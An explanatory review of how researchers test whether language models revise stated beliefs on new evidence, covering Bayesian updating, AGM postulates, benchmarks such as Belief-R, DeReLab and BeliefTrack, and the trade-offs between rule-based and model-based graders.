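# Testing whether language models revise stated beliefs on new evidence, and whether rules or models should grade the answers

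## Stated beliefs, new evidence and grading: the basic ideas

Belief revision means changing a belief in response to new information. Philosophers, logicians and psychologists have long studied it in people and in idealised reasoners. AI researchers now study it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text by predicting one fragment after another. People use these models to read news, research papers and documents from opposing sides, which makes sense only if a model's conclusions depend in some reasonable way on the text it is given.

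In most tests, a model answers a question, sees evidence, and then answers the question again. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, a model first says whether it supports or opposes a policy, such as a ban on single-use plastics. It then does something else, such as reading a long political text, and answers the same question again. The first answer gives the prior and the second gives the posterior. The difference between them is the update, which has a direction (for or against the claim) and a size.

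In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asks for the prior and the posterior in separate calls, so that the model cannot see its first answer when it gives the second. Jhang also introduces the same new sentence in two ways, as "something else you learned" and as something that "someone said", because a reader may reasonably give hearsay less weight than fact.

Researchers speak of *stated* beliefs because nobody has settled whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless (2025)* argues that because models are trained to predict tokens (words or pieces of words), any implicit beliefs they have concern statistical correlations among tokens, not what the words mean. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) adopts a less strict view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who said of raccoons that we can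 call their inner state a "registration" if we like, but we will still use the logic of belief to predict their behaviour. A stated belief is the position or probability a model gives when asked, so researchers can study it without taking a side in this dispute. However, a change in a model's answers does not establish a matching change inside it. Geng and colleagues point out that people's survey answers can also differ from what they think.

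In their 2021 work, Hase and colleagues took small models with about 100 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and edited those parameters directly to correct wrong answers. They then measured how often an edit produced the desired answer (the update success rate) and how often it left other answers unchanged (the retain rate). Even before editing, the models were inconsistent, giving the same answer to two phrasings of a question in only 69.5% of pairs on one dataset and 25.8% on another. Ask-show-ask tests leave the parameters as they are and change only the text given to the model, which is all an ordinary user can change.

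### Ways of reading a belief

The simplest way to measure a model's stated belief is a forced choice, such as yes or no, or support or oppose. The answer is easy to score, but it shows only the model's top choice. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions (2026)* compares ways of asking a model for travel destinations. 300 requests for a single destination produced only two different names, while one request for a full probability distribution produced 35.

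A scale from 0 to 100 can show how strongly a model agrees with a statement. On the scale that Geng and colleagues use, 0 means complete agreement with the opposing statement, 50 means neutrality, and 100 means complete agreement with the supporting statement. The scores measure agreement, so an 80 is not a probability of 0.8. For example, a model can agree quite strongly with a plastics ban without predicting anything.

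Researchers often ask a model for the probability that a factual claim is true. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models (2026)* examines how much this number leaves out. The study infers a belief from many of a model's answers about the same case, then compares how well the inferred belief and the stated probability predict the model's other answers. The stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance for the best models, but was a much poorer summary for weak models. Stated probabilities are also coarse. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, collected 13,056 of them from each model and found that models which write their probability as text used fewer than 100 distinct values. Jhang notes that when a model starts at 100%, researchers cannot see whether supporting evidence influenced it, because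 the probability cannot rise.

Token probabilities let a researcher measure a model's confidence without asking it for a number. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a researcher with access to these can compare the probability of "yes" with that of "no". *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models (2026)* takes three readings for the same yes/no question: the token probability straight away, the token probability after a few sentences of reasoning, and a stated number from 0 to 100. One model in the study was available only through its developer's interface, which did not provide token probabilities, so the first reading was impossible. Researchers disagree about whether token probabilities or stated numbers are better calibrated, meaning closer to how often claims turn out true. *Same Answer, Different Confidence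 (2026)* cites studies that reach opposite conclusions, and reports that the result can depend on the method of comparison, even on the same answers.

Finally, a researcher can let the model write freely and interpret its position afterwards. Getting a probability from free text requires converting words into numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"? (2026)* asks models to assign numbers from 0 to 100 to eleven expressions, from "impossible" through "even chance" to "certain".

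A single model's token probabilities and stated estimates can respond differently to the same evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) either showed models a written record of coin tosses or told them the coin's rate of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the token probability of heads on the next toss followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean following it exactly, but followed a told rate with a slope of only 0.01. Stated estimates in the three smallest models showed the opposite pattern, following a told rate with slopes of 0.5 to 1.0 and the record with slopes of only 0.02 to 0.32. A researcher who measured the prior one way and the posterior the other could therefore find an update that never happened, or miss one that did.

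### What the second answer should be

For probabilities the usual standard is Bayes' theorem. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the Odds Ratio Rule, it amounts to one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

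The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false has a ratio above 1 and raises the odds. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The logarithm of the ratio is called the weight of evidence, and it is convenient because weights can be added instead of multiplying ratios. Igoe and colleagues report it in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm, so a ratio of 4 is about +6 and a ratio of 1/4 is about −6.

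Suppose a model puts a claim at 0.8, which is odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. It reads a study whose result is four times as likely if the claim is true. The odds rise to 16 and the probability to 16/17, or about 0.94. Then it reads a second study, whose result is four times as likely if the claim is *false*. The odds return to 4 and the probability to 0.8. Taking the studies in the other order gives the same answer. (All this assumes that the two results are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. Two reports of one experiment should not count twice.)

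The correct answer is still 0.8, because the two studies cancel each other and give no reason to change the prior. An answer of 0.5 would be right only if the prior had been 0.5. A model could reach 0.5 by ignoring the prior and considering only that the evidence splits evenly. It could also reach 0.5 by counting the opposing study and overlooking the supporting one, since dividing the prior odds of 4 by 4 gives odds of 1. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the answer alone which mistake the model made.

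Balanced evidence can change how firmly a belief is held without changing the probability assigned to it. Li and colleagues give the example of an observer who starts by treating every rate of heads for a coin as equally likely. After either one head in two tosses or twenty heads in forty, the observer predicts a 0.5 chance of heads on the next toss. One more head raises the first prediction to 0.6 but the second only to about 0.51. A test that measures only the probability cannot distinguish the two beliefs while both are at 0.5.

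Sometimes a fall towards 0.5 is the correct response. Suppose a claim began at 0.5 and one laboratory's report, with a likelihood ratio of 4, raised it to 0.8. A second team then gets a conflicting result and, while looking for the reason, discovers that the first laboratory's instrument gave the same reading whatever it measured. The first report now has a ratio of 1, so the belief should return to 0.5, because that is where it stood before the bad report. If the second team's own result has a ratio of 1/4, the belief should then fall to 0.2.

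Philosophers call this kind of discovery an undercutting defeater, as opposed to a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the claim itself is false. In *Defeatism Defeated*, Baker-Hytch and Benton discuss a visitor to a factory who sees red-looking widgets on a conveyor belt and then hears from an employee that red lights are shining on them. On the standard account, the probability that the widgets are red reverts to roughly what it was before the visitor looked. Baker-Hytch and Benton criticise this account as a theory of how people lose knowledge, and one of their objections matters for test design. The calculation works if the visitor's evidence was that the widgets *look* red, but if the evidence was that they *are* red, no remark about the lighting can lower the probability. The same ambiguity arises when a prompt tells a model that it has "learned" something. The model may take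 the content as settled, in which case later doubts about the source give it no reason to revise its belief.

Counting the pieces of evidence on each side is also no substitute for weighing them. Under the rule that Li and colleagues use, eight heads in ten tosses give a predicted chance of heads of 0.75. Ten more tosses with five heads correctly lower it to about 0.64, because an even split is evidence against a coin that lands heads three times in four.

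Researchers can also judge belief revision by standards other than Bayes' theorem. The AGM postulates, a set of conditions on rational belief change, apply to claims that a reasoner simply accepts or gives up. When nobody knows the likelihoods, a researcher can still check the martingale property, under which a rational forecaster cannot predict the direction of her own next update.

### Mixed, ambivalent and irrelevant material

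The two opposing studies are an example of mixed evidence, a set in which some items support the claim and others oppose it. Ambivalent evidence is a single item that is inconclusive or points both ways, such as a trial too small to detect the effect it was looking for. Irrelevant text has no bearing on the claim. The right posterior may equal the prior in all three cases, but a model has to reach it differently in each. It must weigh mixed items against one another, and its answer stays the same only if the weights cancel. It must treat an ambivalent item as relevant but weak evidence, and it must ignore irrelevant text. Igoe and colleagues put supporting, refuting and inconclusive results together in their evidence pools, so they can compare a model's updates on each type.

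Papers do not use these words consistently. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) call a passage "contradictory" when it contains the correct sentences plus negated versions of half of them, which is mixed evidence as defined here. Their "conflicting" passages replace every correct sentence with a false counterpart, so those are one-sided. Their irrelevant passages came from other questions. On science questions, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, stated an average confidence of 0.85 with no passage and 0.71 with an irrelevant one, though irrelevant text should not have changed its confidence. With the contradictory passage it stated 0.95, almost the same as with the correct passage alone (0.94). The model was rating its own answer, which could differ between conditions, so these figures do not track confidence in one fixed claim across several kinds of evidence.

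### Two opposite errors

A model can err by keeping a stated belief that the evidence warrants changing, or by changing its position without sufficient evidence. *DERELAB (2026)*, a benchmark of reasoning about rules with exceptions, found the first error in several models that correctly labelled a new piece of information as weakening a conclusion but, in the same turn, still answered yes when asked whether the conclusion followed. *BeliefShift (2026)* addresses the second error and distinguishes revision, which outside evidence causes, from drift, in which a position changes without new information.

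A test needs items that can expose both a model that always reverses its answer and one that never does. The first gets full marks on 100 items where the evidence ought to reverse the answer, and the second gets full marks on 100 items with irrelevant text, but each scores 50% on the two sets combined. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models (2026)* includes a control of this sort, in which a speaker's first remark suggests something and the next remark cancels the suggestion, strengthens it or leaves it unchanged. Jhang pairs every claim with one sentence that strengthens it and one that weakens it, and averages the movement in the expected directions, so a model that raises its probability by the same amount after every sentence scores zero.

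The annotations in Jhang's data give only the direction in which each sentence should shift a belief, so they can show that a model updated in the wrong direction but not whether the update was the right size. Jhang therefore does not claim that models update too much or too little.

### Two kinds of grader, and two jobs

A rule-based or model-based grader can score the second answer. A rule-based grader is a fixed procedure, such as an exact match, a formula or a program that checks symbols. A model-based grader is a language model that reads the answer and scores or labels it. Some papers call the first a rule-based verifier and the second an LLM judge or a model-based verifier.

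In the two-study example, the answer key gives 0.8. If the model replies, "The studies offset each other, so I would still say four in five," a rule that searches for the string "0.8" marks the answer wrong, which is a false rejection. A language model acting as grader can recognise that four in five is 0.8 and mark the answer correct. If the model instead replies, "I was at 0.8, but with the studies split I call it a toss-up," the same rule finds "0.8" and marks the answer correct, which is a false acceptance. A model-based grader ought to notice the toss-up, but such graders also make mistakes, and researchers have measured how often each kind of grader is wrong.

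Rules can also be subtler than string matching. Igoe and colleagues use the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower scores are better. An answer of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim above proves true and 0.64 if it proves false, while an answer of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. One outcome is therefore weak evidence of which answer is better, but over many claims of which 80% are true, 0.8 averages 0.16 and 0.5 averages 0.25.

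The choice of rule also limits what a researcher can observe. If a model's stated probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a yes/no match records "yes" both times and shows no update, even though the odds have fallen from 9 to 1.5, a factor of six. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 does register because it crosses 0.5, but the odds change by a factor of only about 1.5. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study, which counted a belief as updated only when the model's output changed and ignored shifts in the underlying probabilities.

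Either kind of grader may have to identify the position an answer takes and judge whether that position is right. Geng and colleagues needed only the first task when they had their models choose actions as well as state opinions. They used a second language model, GPT-5-mini, to identify which position an action reflected. Choosing utensils that are not single-use, for example, would count as support for the plastics ban. A person can check this kind of grading against the text without knowing the correct posterior. The grader needs an answer key, or a substitute for one, only to judge whether the position is right.

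A test can separate reading an answer from grading it. For example, a language model can convert "four in five" to 0.8, and a formula can then compare 0.8 with the answer key. If one model does both at once, a low score may mean that the model misread the answer or that it disagreed with it, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. The problem is worse for contested questions because they have no answer key, so a model told to judge correctness has little to go on except the position it would have taken itself.

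## Withdrawing a logical conclusion: Belief-R and later tests

Logic problems are a natural place to look for a firm answer key, because a proof can settle whether a conclusion follows. But in classical logic, a new premise never requires withdrawing a conclusion, because whatever followed from the original premises still follows. This property is called monotonicity, and everyday reasoning lacks it. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Tweety the bird. Birds usually fly, so a reader concludes that Tweety flies. On learning that Tweety is a penguin, the reader withdraws that conclusion but still thinks that Tweety is a bird and that birds usually fly. This is called defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion is reasonable but later information can defeat it.

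### An item from Belief-R

Wilie and colleagues built a dataset of such cases, Belief-R, from a task that the psychologist Ruth Byrne gave to people in 1989. One item starts with the premises that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. The model should conclude that she will study late. The researchers then add a third premise and ask again, and the model picks one of three answers: she will study late, she will not, or she may or may not.

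In one version, the third premise is that if the library stays open, she will study late there. Most people take this to mean that the library has to be open, so the essay alone is no longer enough to conclude that she will study late, and the expected answer becomes "may or may not". In the other version, the third premise is that if she has textbooks to read, she will study late. Textbooks are an additional reason to go to the library and don't make the essay a weaker one, so the conclusion should stay.

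Belief-R contains 1,074 items that call for revising the conclusion and 670 that call for keeping it. The example above uses modus ponens, but half of the items in each group use modus tollens, which runs the inference backwards. In that version of the example, the student is not studying late in the library, so the reader concludes that she has no essay to finish. After a reminder about opening hours, a closed library could also explain her absence, so she may or may not have an essay.

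The combined score, which Wilie and colleagues call BREU, is the unweighted average of a model's accuracy on the items that call for revision and its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy over all the items pooled together would be a worse measure, because a model that always answered "may or may not" would score 62%.

### The score of a model that never revises

Since the two groups count equally, a model that never revises scores 50, and so does one that always switches to "may or may not". The best result in the study was 51.74, from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models and ran the eight largest with three styles of prompt each. Only nine of those 24 runs scored above 50. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference on average. (All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers describe an old generation of models.)

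Wilie and colleagues also report a trade-off, in which models that did better on one group of items usually did worse on the other. Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta, got 11% of the revision items right and 92% of the others, while Mixtral 8x22B, in its best run, got 44% and 53%. Models could produce this pattern without being able to tell the two groups apart. A model that answered "may or may not" on a random 10% of items, whatever the third premise was, would get 10% and 90%. If it gave that answer on 45% of items, it would get 45% and 55%. The two scores would always average 50%. GPT-4 Turbo came close to this, answering "may or may not" on 16.8% of the items that called for it and possibly on as many as 13.3% of the items that did not. So the trade-off probably reflects how readily each model said "may or may not" more than any conflict between two abilities.

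### Where the labels come from

The answer key, however, conflicts with classical logic. The models were asked what "necessarily had to follow" if the premises were true, and in classical logic it follows in both versions that she will study late. Under the premise about the library, an open library is enough for her to study late, but she doesn't necessarily need one. A model that applied classical logic perfectly would therefore refuse to revise on every item and score 50, the same as a model that cannot revise at all.

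Wilie and colleagues know that the third premise does not state the requirement, and they rely on people to supply it. They had GPT-4-series models write the premises from a public collection of everyday causes and effects, then asked five paid workers per question which answer followed. They kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed. This removed about a third of the data and raised Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect, from 0.573 to 0.697. The workers saw only the modus ponens items. The researchers carried the labels over to the backwards items, which make up half of the dataset.

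This is a sensible way to find out how people usually read such sentences, and a model that talks to people should read them the same way. But the answer key records human judgments, not logical proofs. A model that gets a revision item wrong may have failed to withdraw a conclusion, or it may have taken the word "necessarily" literally, and the score is the same either way. The filter also removed the items on which people disagree, where it would have been hardest to call a model's choice an error.

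### Taking premises away

A test can avoid this problem by removing a premise instead of adding one. Even in classical logic, removing a premise can leave a conclusion unsupported. For example, if all librarians have keys and Ana is a librarian, then Ana has a key. Without the premise that Ana is a librarian, it no longer follows that she has a key. If we then add that she works nights and that all night staff have keys, the conclusion follows again. A program can check each step without relying on people's interpretations of the sentences.

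In *ReviseQA*, a 2025 benchmark, Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona test belief revision over several turns of conversation. At each turn, they add or remove facts and rules and ask the model to reassess its conclusion. They report that models often fail to stay logically consistent.

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) makes one edit to each problem, which can add support for the conclusion, remove support, add a fact that defeats the conclusion, or add something irrelevant. It measures how often a model keeps an outdated answer (inertia), changes an answer that should have stayed the same (over-flipping), or says "uncertain". The first two rates use only problems that the model got right before the edit. The Belief-R score has no such restriction.

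Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 20 of 30 problems correctly before the edit and 14 after it. It got every problem right when the edit added support, and every problem wrong when the edit removed support or introduced a defeating fact. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" to all 30 edited problems and was right on 12 of them, because "uncertain" is the correct answer once support is gone. Without the separate count of "uncertain" answers, those 12 would have looked like successful revision. The study tested four small models on 20 or 30 problems each, so it shows that these errors exist and can be told apart, but not how common they are in larger models.

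### The AGM postulates as test items

Both tests check one conclusion at a time. A theory of belief revision should also cover everything else the reasoner believes. The best-known theory, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose joint paper appeared in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains, AGM represents beliefs as sentences in a formal language. Its postulates are conditions that the revised set of beliefs should meet, but the theory does not compute that set.

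*AGM-Bench* (2026) turns six such conditions into 2,400 synthetic test scenarios. To illustrate these conditions, suppose a visitor believes that the museum is open today, that the café is open whenever the museum is, and that entry costs £10.

| Postulate | In plain words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Accept the new claim. | Told that the museum is closed, she believes that it is closed. |
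| Consistency | Unless the new claim contradicts itself, end up with beliefs that do not contradict one another. | She stops believing that the museum is open. |
| Inclusion | Add nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the new claim jointly imply. | Told that it is raining, she does not conclude that the trains are late. |
| Vacuity | If the new claim is compatible with the old beliefs, keep all of them and add it. | Told that it is raining, she still believes that the museum is open. |
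| Extensionality | Treat logically equivalent claims alike. | "The museum and café are closed" has the same effect as "the café and museum are closed". |
| Preservation | Keep beliefs that have nothing to do with the new claim. | Told that the museum is closed, she still believes that entry costs £10. |

The seven models in *AGM-Bench* accepted the new claim (Success) and avoided contradiction (Consistency) at high rates. However, they regularly drew unsupported conclusions, which violates Inclusion, and dropped beliefs that the new claim gave them no reason to drop, which violates Preservation.

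*Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) gives Preservation as another name for Vacuity, whereas *AGM-Bench* lists the two separately and explains Preservation as the stability of unrelated beliefs. The standard AGM postulates do not guarantee that stability. They are all satisfied by full-meet revision, in which a reasoner responds to every contradiction by discarding all her old beliefs and keeping only the new claim and what follows from it. So a model that drops its belief about the price of entry when told that the museum is closed breaks a sensible rule that has been added to AGM.

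The visitor's only reason to believe the café was open was that the museum was open, so presumably she should now withdraw her belief about the café too. But *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that AGM does not distinguish derived beliefs from underived ones. Her set of beliefs therefore does not record that her belief about the café depended on her belief about the museum. A test author who wants a single right answer about the café has to supply that link.

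The Belief-R answer key also conflicts with AGM. The premise that the student will study late if the library stays open is compatible with everything the reader already believes, so under Vacuity the reader must keep the conclusion that she will study late. This holds even if the premise means that she can study late *only* if the library is open, because the reader already believes that she will study late and should therefore infer that the library will be open. To reach the key's answer, the reader has to reinterpret the first premise as a rule of thumb with unstated conditions. A model with full marks on Belief-R would therefore fail a Vacuity test built from the same sentences, taken literally.

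The original postulates cover only a single step, as *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) points out, so *AGM-Bench* uses four more from Darwiche and Pearl for revision in several steps. Two of them cover cases where an earlier message should make no difference. If the visitor hears that the museum is closed and later that the museum and the café are both closed, she should believe what she would have believed after the later message alone. The same applies if she hears that the museum is open and later that it is closed. The other two protect the earlier message. Suppose she hears that it is raining and later receives another message. If the later message alone would have led her to believe that it is raining, she must believe it after hearing both. If the later message alone would not have led her to deny that it is raining, she must not deny it after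 hearing both. Full-meet revision is incompatible with this set of postulates.

Over repeated revisions, the models in *AGM-Bench* kept claims that the scenario had retracted and dropped beliefs that the new information did not affect. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason at length, did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions, but their performance declined faster over a sequence of revisions.

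### Accepting everything one hears

Whether a high rate of Success is good depends on the new information. In a puzzle, the author stipulates that a claim is true, and the solver should accept it. Evidence rarely comes with such a guarantee. Suppose a reader learns from one trial that a drug works and from an equally good trial that it does not. If the reader treats each result as a plain claim, Success requires believing whichever came last, so the conclusion depends on the order. Under Bayes' theorem, the two results cancel in either order. A model that accepted every claim it was given would get full marks for Success but would be useless for weighing mixed evidence.

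This can be repaired by changing either the claim or the postulate. If the new information is that a trial *reported* that the drug works, the reader can accept the report and still doubt the drug. The Success postulate is then harmless but unhelpful, because the hard part is deciding what the report shows about the drug. The alternative is to change the postulate. *From Doyle to AGM* describes AGM as assuming full deference to new information, and traces a family of alternatives that drop this assumption. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) studies one of these, credibility-limited revision, which lets the reasoner reject a claim. This is the better standard for tests with unreliable sources, though someone then has to decide which sources are credible.

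Some problems in *DERELAB*, the benchmark of rules with exceptions, include this decision. These problems state that Expert A is generally more reliable than Expert B. If B then contradicts something A has already said, the model should keep its conclusion, even though doing so violates Success.

### The confirmation-bias gap in DeReLab

DeReLab, published in August 2026, also deals with the ambiguity in Belief-R. It tells the model explicitly that the rules hold in general but that specific exceptions override them. Its objects have invented names, so a model cannot rely on memorized facts about real things such as penguins. A typical conversation might state that tools are generally made of titanium and that the Zibber is a tool, then ask whether the Zibber is made of titanium. The conversation then adds new facts one at a time, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" after each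 one. A program works out the correct answer by tracing the chains of rules from the object to the property. More specific information overrides more general information, and when two chains conflict and neither is more specific, the answer is "unknown". The main set has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions.

Some conversations follow a chain of such rules (default reasoning). Others pass a property down a hierarchy of categories (inheritance reasoning). In both, *DERELAB* looks at the turns where the model's previous answer was "yes" and computes

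gap = accuracy when the new fact supports the conclusion − accuracy when the new fact weakens it

A gap of 0 means the model handles both kinds of fact equally well. *DERELAB* reads a positive gap as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits an existing belief and resist evidence against it. It tested ten model configurations on two types of reasoning. Of the 20 combinations, 19 allowed a significance test, and 17 of those showed a significant gap. The table gives some results for default reasoning and the gaps from *DERELAB*'s second run, which covered six models.

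| Model | Accuracy, supporting fact | Accuracy, weakening fact | Gap | Gap with question order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.970 | 0.035 | 0.935 | not run |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.976 | 0.307 | 0.670 | 0.816 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.950 | 0.868 | 0.082 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.881 | 0.873 | 0.008 | not run |
| Gemma-4-MoE | 0.954 | 0.961 | −0.007 | 0.259 |

Qwen3-32B became far more accurate on weakening facts and somewhat less accurate on supporting ones with "thinking" on, meaning that it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Its gap of 0.008 is one of the 17 significant results, although *DERELAB* calls the effect negligible.

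A preference for the word "yes" could produce the gap, because the correct answer is "yes" after a supporting fact and normally "no" after a weakening one. A program that always printed "yes" would have a gap close to 1 without any attachment to a belief, and so would a program that repeated its previous answer. Turns where the model had said "no" and then received a supporting fact would distinguish the two, since a preference for "yes" would raise accuracy there and repeating the previous answer would lower it. *DERELAB* does not analyse these turns. A general preference for "yes" is unlikely to be the whole explanation for GPT-5.1, which answered correctly after 71% of weakening facts in inheritance reasoning, but the model may have had such a preference in the default format.

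Some of the errors may be answers of "unknown" rather than failures to revise. DeReLab weakens a conclusion either by denying it directly or by saying that the object is an exception to the rule. The second wording is an undercutting defeater. It leaves open what the Zibber is made of, so "unknown" is a defensible reply, but the answer key has "no". *DERELAB* does not break the wrong answers down into "yes" and "unknown", but GPT-5-mini's results give some reason to suspect that some were "unknown". It answered correctly after only 20% of weakening facts, yet when the correct answer changed over a run of updates, it ended on its own opening answer only 2% of the time. The two figures cover different turns, so they do not prove that the model was moving to "unknown", but a model that simply kept its original answers would be unlikely to produce both.

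The order of the questions also affects the results. In default reasoning, DeReLab asks two questions after each fact: whether the conclusion holds, and whether the fact strengthened or weakened it. A reversed run asked the second question first. The gap stayed about the same for Gemma-4-31B and grew for the other five models, so the usual order did not create it. For Gemma-4-MoE, the usual order had hidden it. The reversed run cast more doubt on the finding that some models recognise a weakening fact and still fail to revise. Gemma-4-31B labelled 97% of weakening facts correctly in the usual order, but only 26% when that question came first. Much of its apparent understanding of the evidence seems to have depended on answering the other question first. GPT-5.1, which had the largest gap, was not among the six models tested in reverse.

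### What exact matching can and cannot record

All the tests with reported scores here offer a short list of possible answers, so grading needs no judgement. Belief-R asks for the letter of an option and counts a badly formatted reply as an error. DeReLab asks for a single word. Dhanda compares the token probabilities of "true", "false" and "uncertain" instead of using the model's written answer. A rule-based grader almost never misreads such answers, and using a language model as the grader would add cost and a new source of mistakes. If a score is misleading, the cause is the answer key or the choice of items.

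Grading a forced choice by matching answers misses any change in confidence that leaves the top answer in place. *DERELAB* shows how large these changes can be. For some of the inheritance problems, it also recorded the probability that models assigned to the correct answer. For Gemma-4-31B, that probability fell by about six percentage points with each additional step between the new fact and the conclusion.

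## Puzzles whose correct belief can be computed: BeliefTrack and BayesBench

The answer key in Belief-R depended on how people read a sentence. A puzzle author can avoid this by listing every possible answer in advance and what each one predicts. A short program can then work out which answers fit any sequence of evidence. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* to build BeliefTrack, a benchmark with two kinds of puzzle. In Rule Discovery, a model tracks which rules could explain how a host labels triples of numbers. In Circuit Diagnosis, it tracks which faults could explain the readings from a broken circuit.

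### A rule-discovery puzzle in three turns

Rule Discovery adapts a task that the psychologist Peter Wason gave to people in 1960. The model gets a list of candidate rules, one of which is the hidden rule. At each turn, the host shows a triple and labels it YES if it satisfies the hidden rule and NO otherwise. The model replies with every rule that fits all the labels so far. Xu and colleagues' published prompt lists ten rules, but four are enough for an example.

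| Candidate rule | Prediction for (2, 4, 9) | Prediction for (8, 1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers ascend | YES | NO |
| The sum is greater than 10 | YES | YES |
| The sum is divisible by 3 | YES | NO |
| The largest and smallest numbers differ by at most 5 | NO | NO |

1. The host labels (2, 4, 9) YES. The rule about the largest and smallest numbers predicted NO, so it drops out and three rules remain.
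2. The host labels (8, 1, 4) NO. The rule that the sum is greater than 10 predicted YES, so it drops out too. The correct list is now "ascend" and "divisible by 3".
3. The host issues a correction: the label for (8, 1, 4) should have been YES. Both rules on the list predicted NO, so they drop out. The rule that the sum is greater than 10 fits both labels and returns as the only survivor.

The grader is a symbolic checker, a program that compares each rule's predictions with the labels. After a correction, it rechecks the full list of rules, so a rejected rule can return. A model that only narrowed its previous list would end with no rules, and a model that ignored the correction would still have the two wrong rules.

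Under Bayes' theorem, every rule gives each label a probability of 1 or 0, so a single contrary label reduces a rule's odds to zero, and only a correction can restore them. Rules that fit the label keep their odds relative to one another. Genuine labels never conflict with one another, because one hidden rule produces them all, so BeliefTrack contains no mixed evidence in the sense used here. Its corrections are more like learning that a laboratory's instrument was faulty.

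### Three kinds of failure

Xu and colleagues measure three errors:

- **Failed Stay:** new evidence leaves the correct list unchanged, but the model gives a wrong list.
- **Failed Update:** a correction changes the correct list, but the model gives a wrong list.
- **Failed Isolation:** the model gives the correct list when it sees only the evidence, but a wrong one when the host adds an irrelevant remark.

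The irrelevant remarks promote a wrong answer through flattery, a confident assertion or time pressure. Confident assertions, such as "I am certain that the correct hypothesis is…", harmed performance the most.

The names of these errors don't quite match their definitions. A model that had the wrong list before the new evidence and repeats it commits a Failed Stay, even though its answer didn't change. DeltaLogic avoided this by computing its rates only on problems that the model had got right before the edit. A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with holding or revising a belief. In one conversation that Xu and colleagues print, the host labels (9, −3, −6) NO. One candidate rule requires the middle number to be the highest or lowest of the three. Since −3 is neither, this rule also predicts NO and should be kept. The model worked out that the triple broke the rule, but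 eliminated the rule anyway, as if correctly predicting NO counted against it.

The researchers run each test conversation three times and count it as a failure if any run goes wrong. A model that errs independently in 20% of runs gets all three right only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of the time, so its reported failure rate is 48.8%. If its errors always fell on the same conversations, the reported rate would stay at 20%. A reported rate of 47% is compatible with an error rate per run anywhere from about 16% to 47%. This is a reasonable way to measure reliability, but the reported rate can be much higher than the chance of an error in a single run.

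The table gives the failure rates, in percent, for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba.

| Puzzle | Version of the model | Failed Stay | Failed Update | Failed Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule Discovery | Original | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 |
| Rule Discovery | Original, with added instructions | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 |
| Rule Discovery | Trained on rules | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| Rule Discovery | Trained on circuits | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 |
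| Circuit Diagnosis | Original | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |
| Circuit Diagnosis | Original, with added instructions | 47.4 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
| Circuit Diagnosis | Trained on rules | 20.0 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
| Circuit Diagnosis | Trained on circuits | 12.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

Before training, the older Qwen2.5-7B failed 97% to 99% of the time on every measure. Larger models did better. In a pilot on 135 rule puzzles with irrelevant remarks, the error rate was 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 46.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus. The two small models also became less reliable as the amount of redundant evidence grew, and as more turns separated a wrong label from its correction.

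Each Failed Isolation rate for Qwen3.5-9B is based on only 43 conversations, so 83.7% means 36 failures and 18.6% means eight. Random errors can also produce this failure, when a model happens to get the clean conversation right and the one with remarks wrong. If the remarks had no effect and all the runs were independent, this would happen in at most a quarter of pairs, and at least once in three pairs for at most 57.8% of samples. The original model's 83.7% is well above that limit, so the remarks did influence it. But the trained model's 18.6% could come entirely from a random error rate of about 7% per conversation.

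### When instructions help

The added instructions told the model to keep a set of valid evidence, disregard opinions, recheck every candidate at each turn, and restore candidates after a correction. The checker follows the same procedure, but describing it to Qwen3.5-9B barely helped. The instructions helped Qwen2.5-7B more, especially on circuits, where Failed Stay fell from 99% to 48%, but the model still failed to update in 88% of cases.

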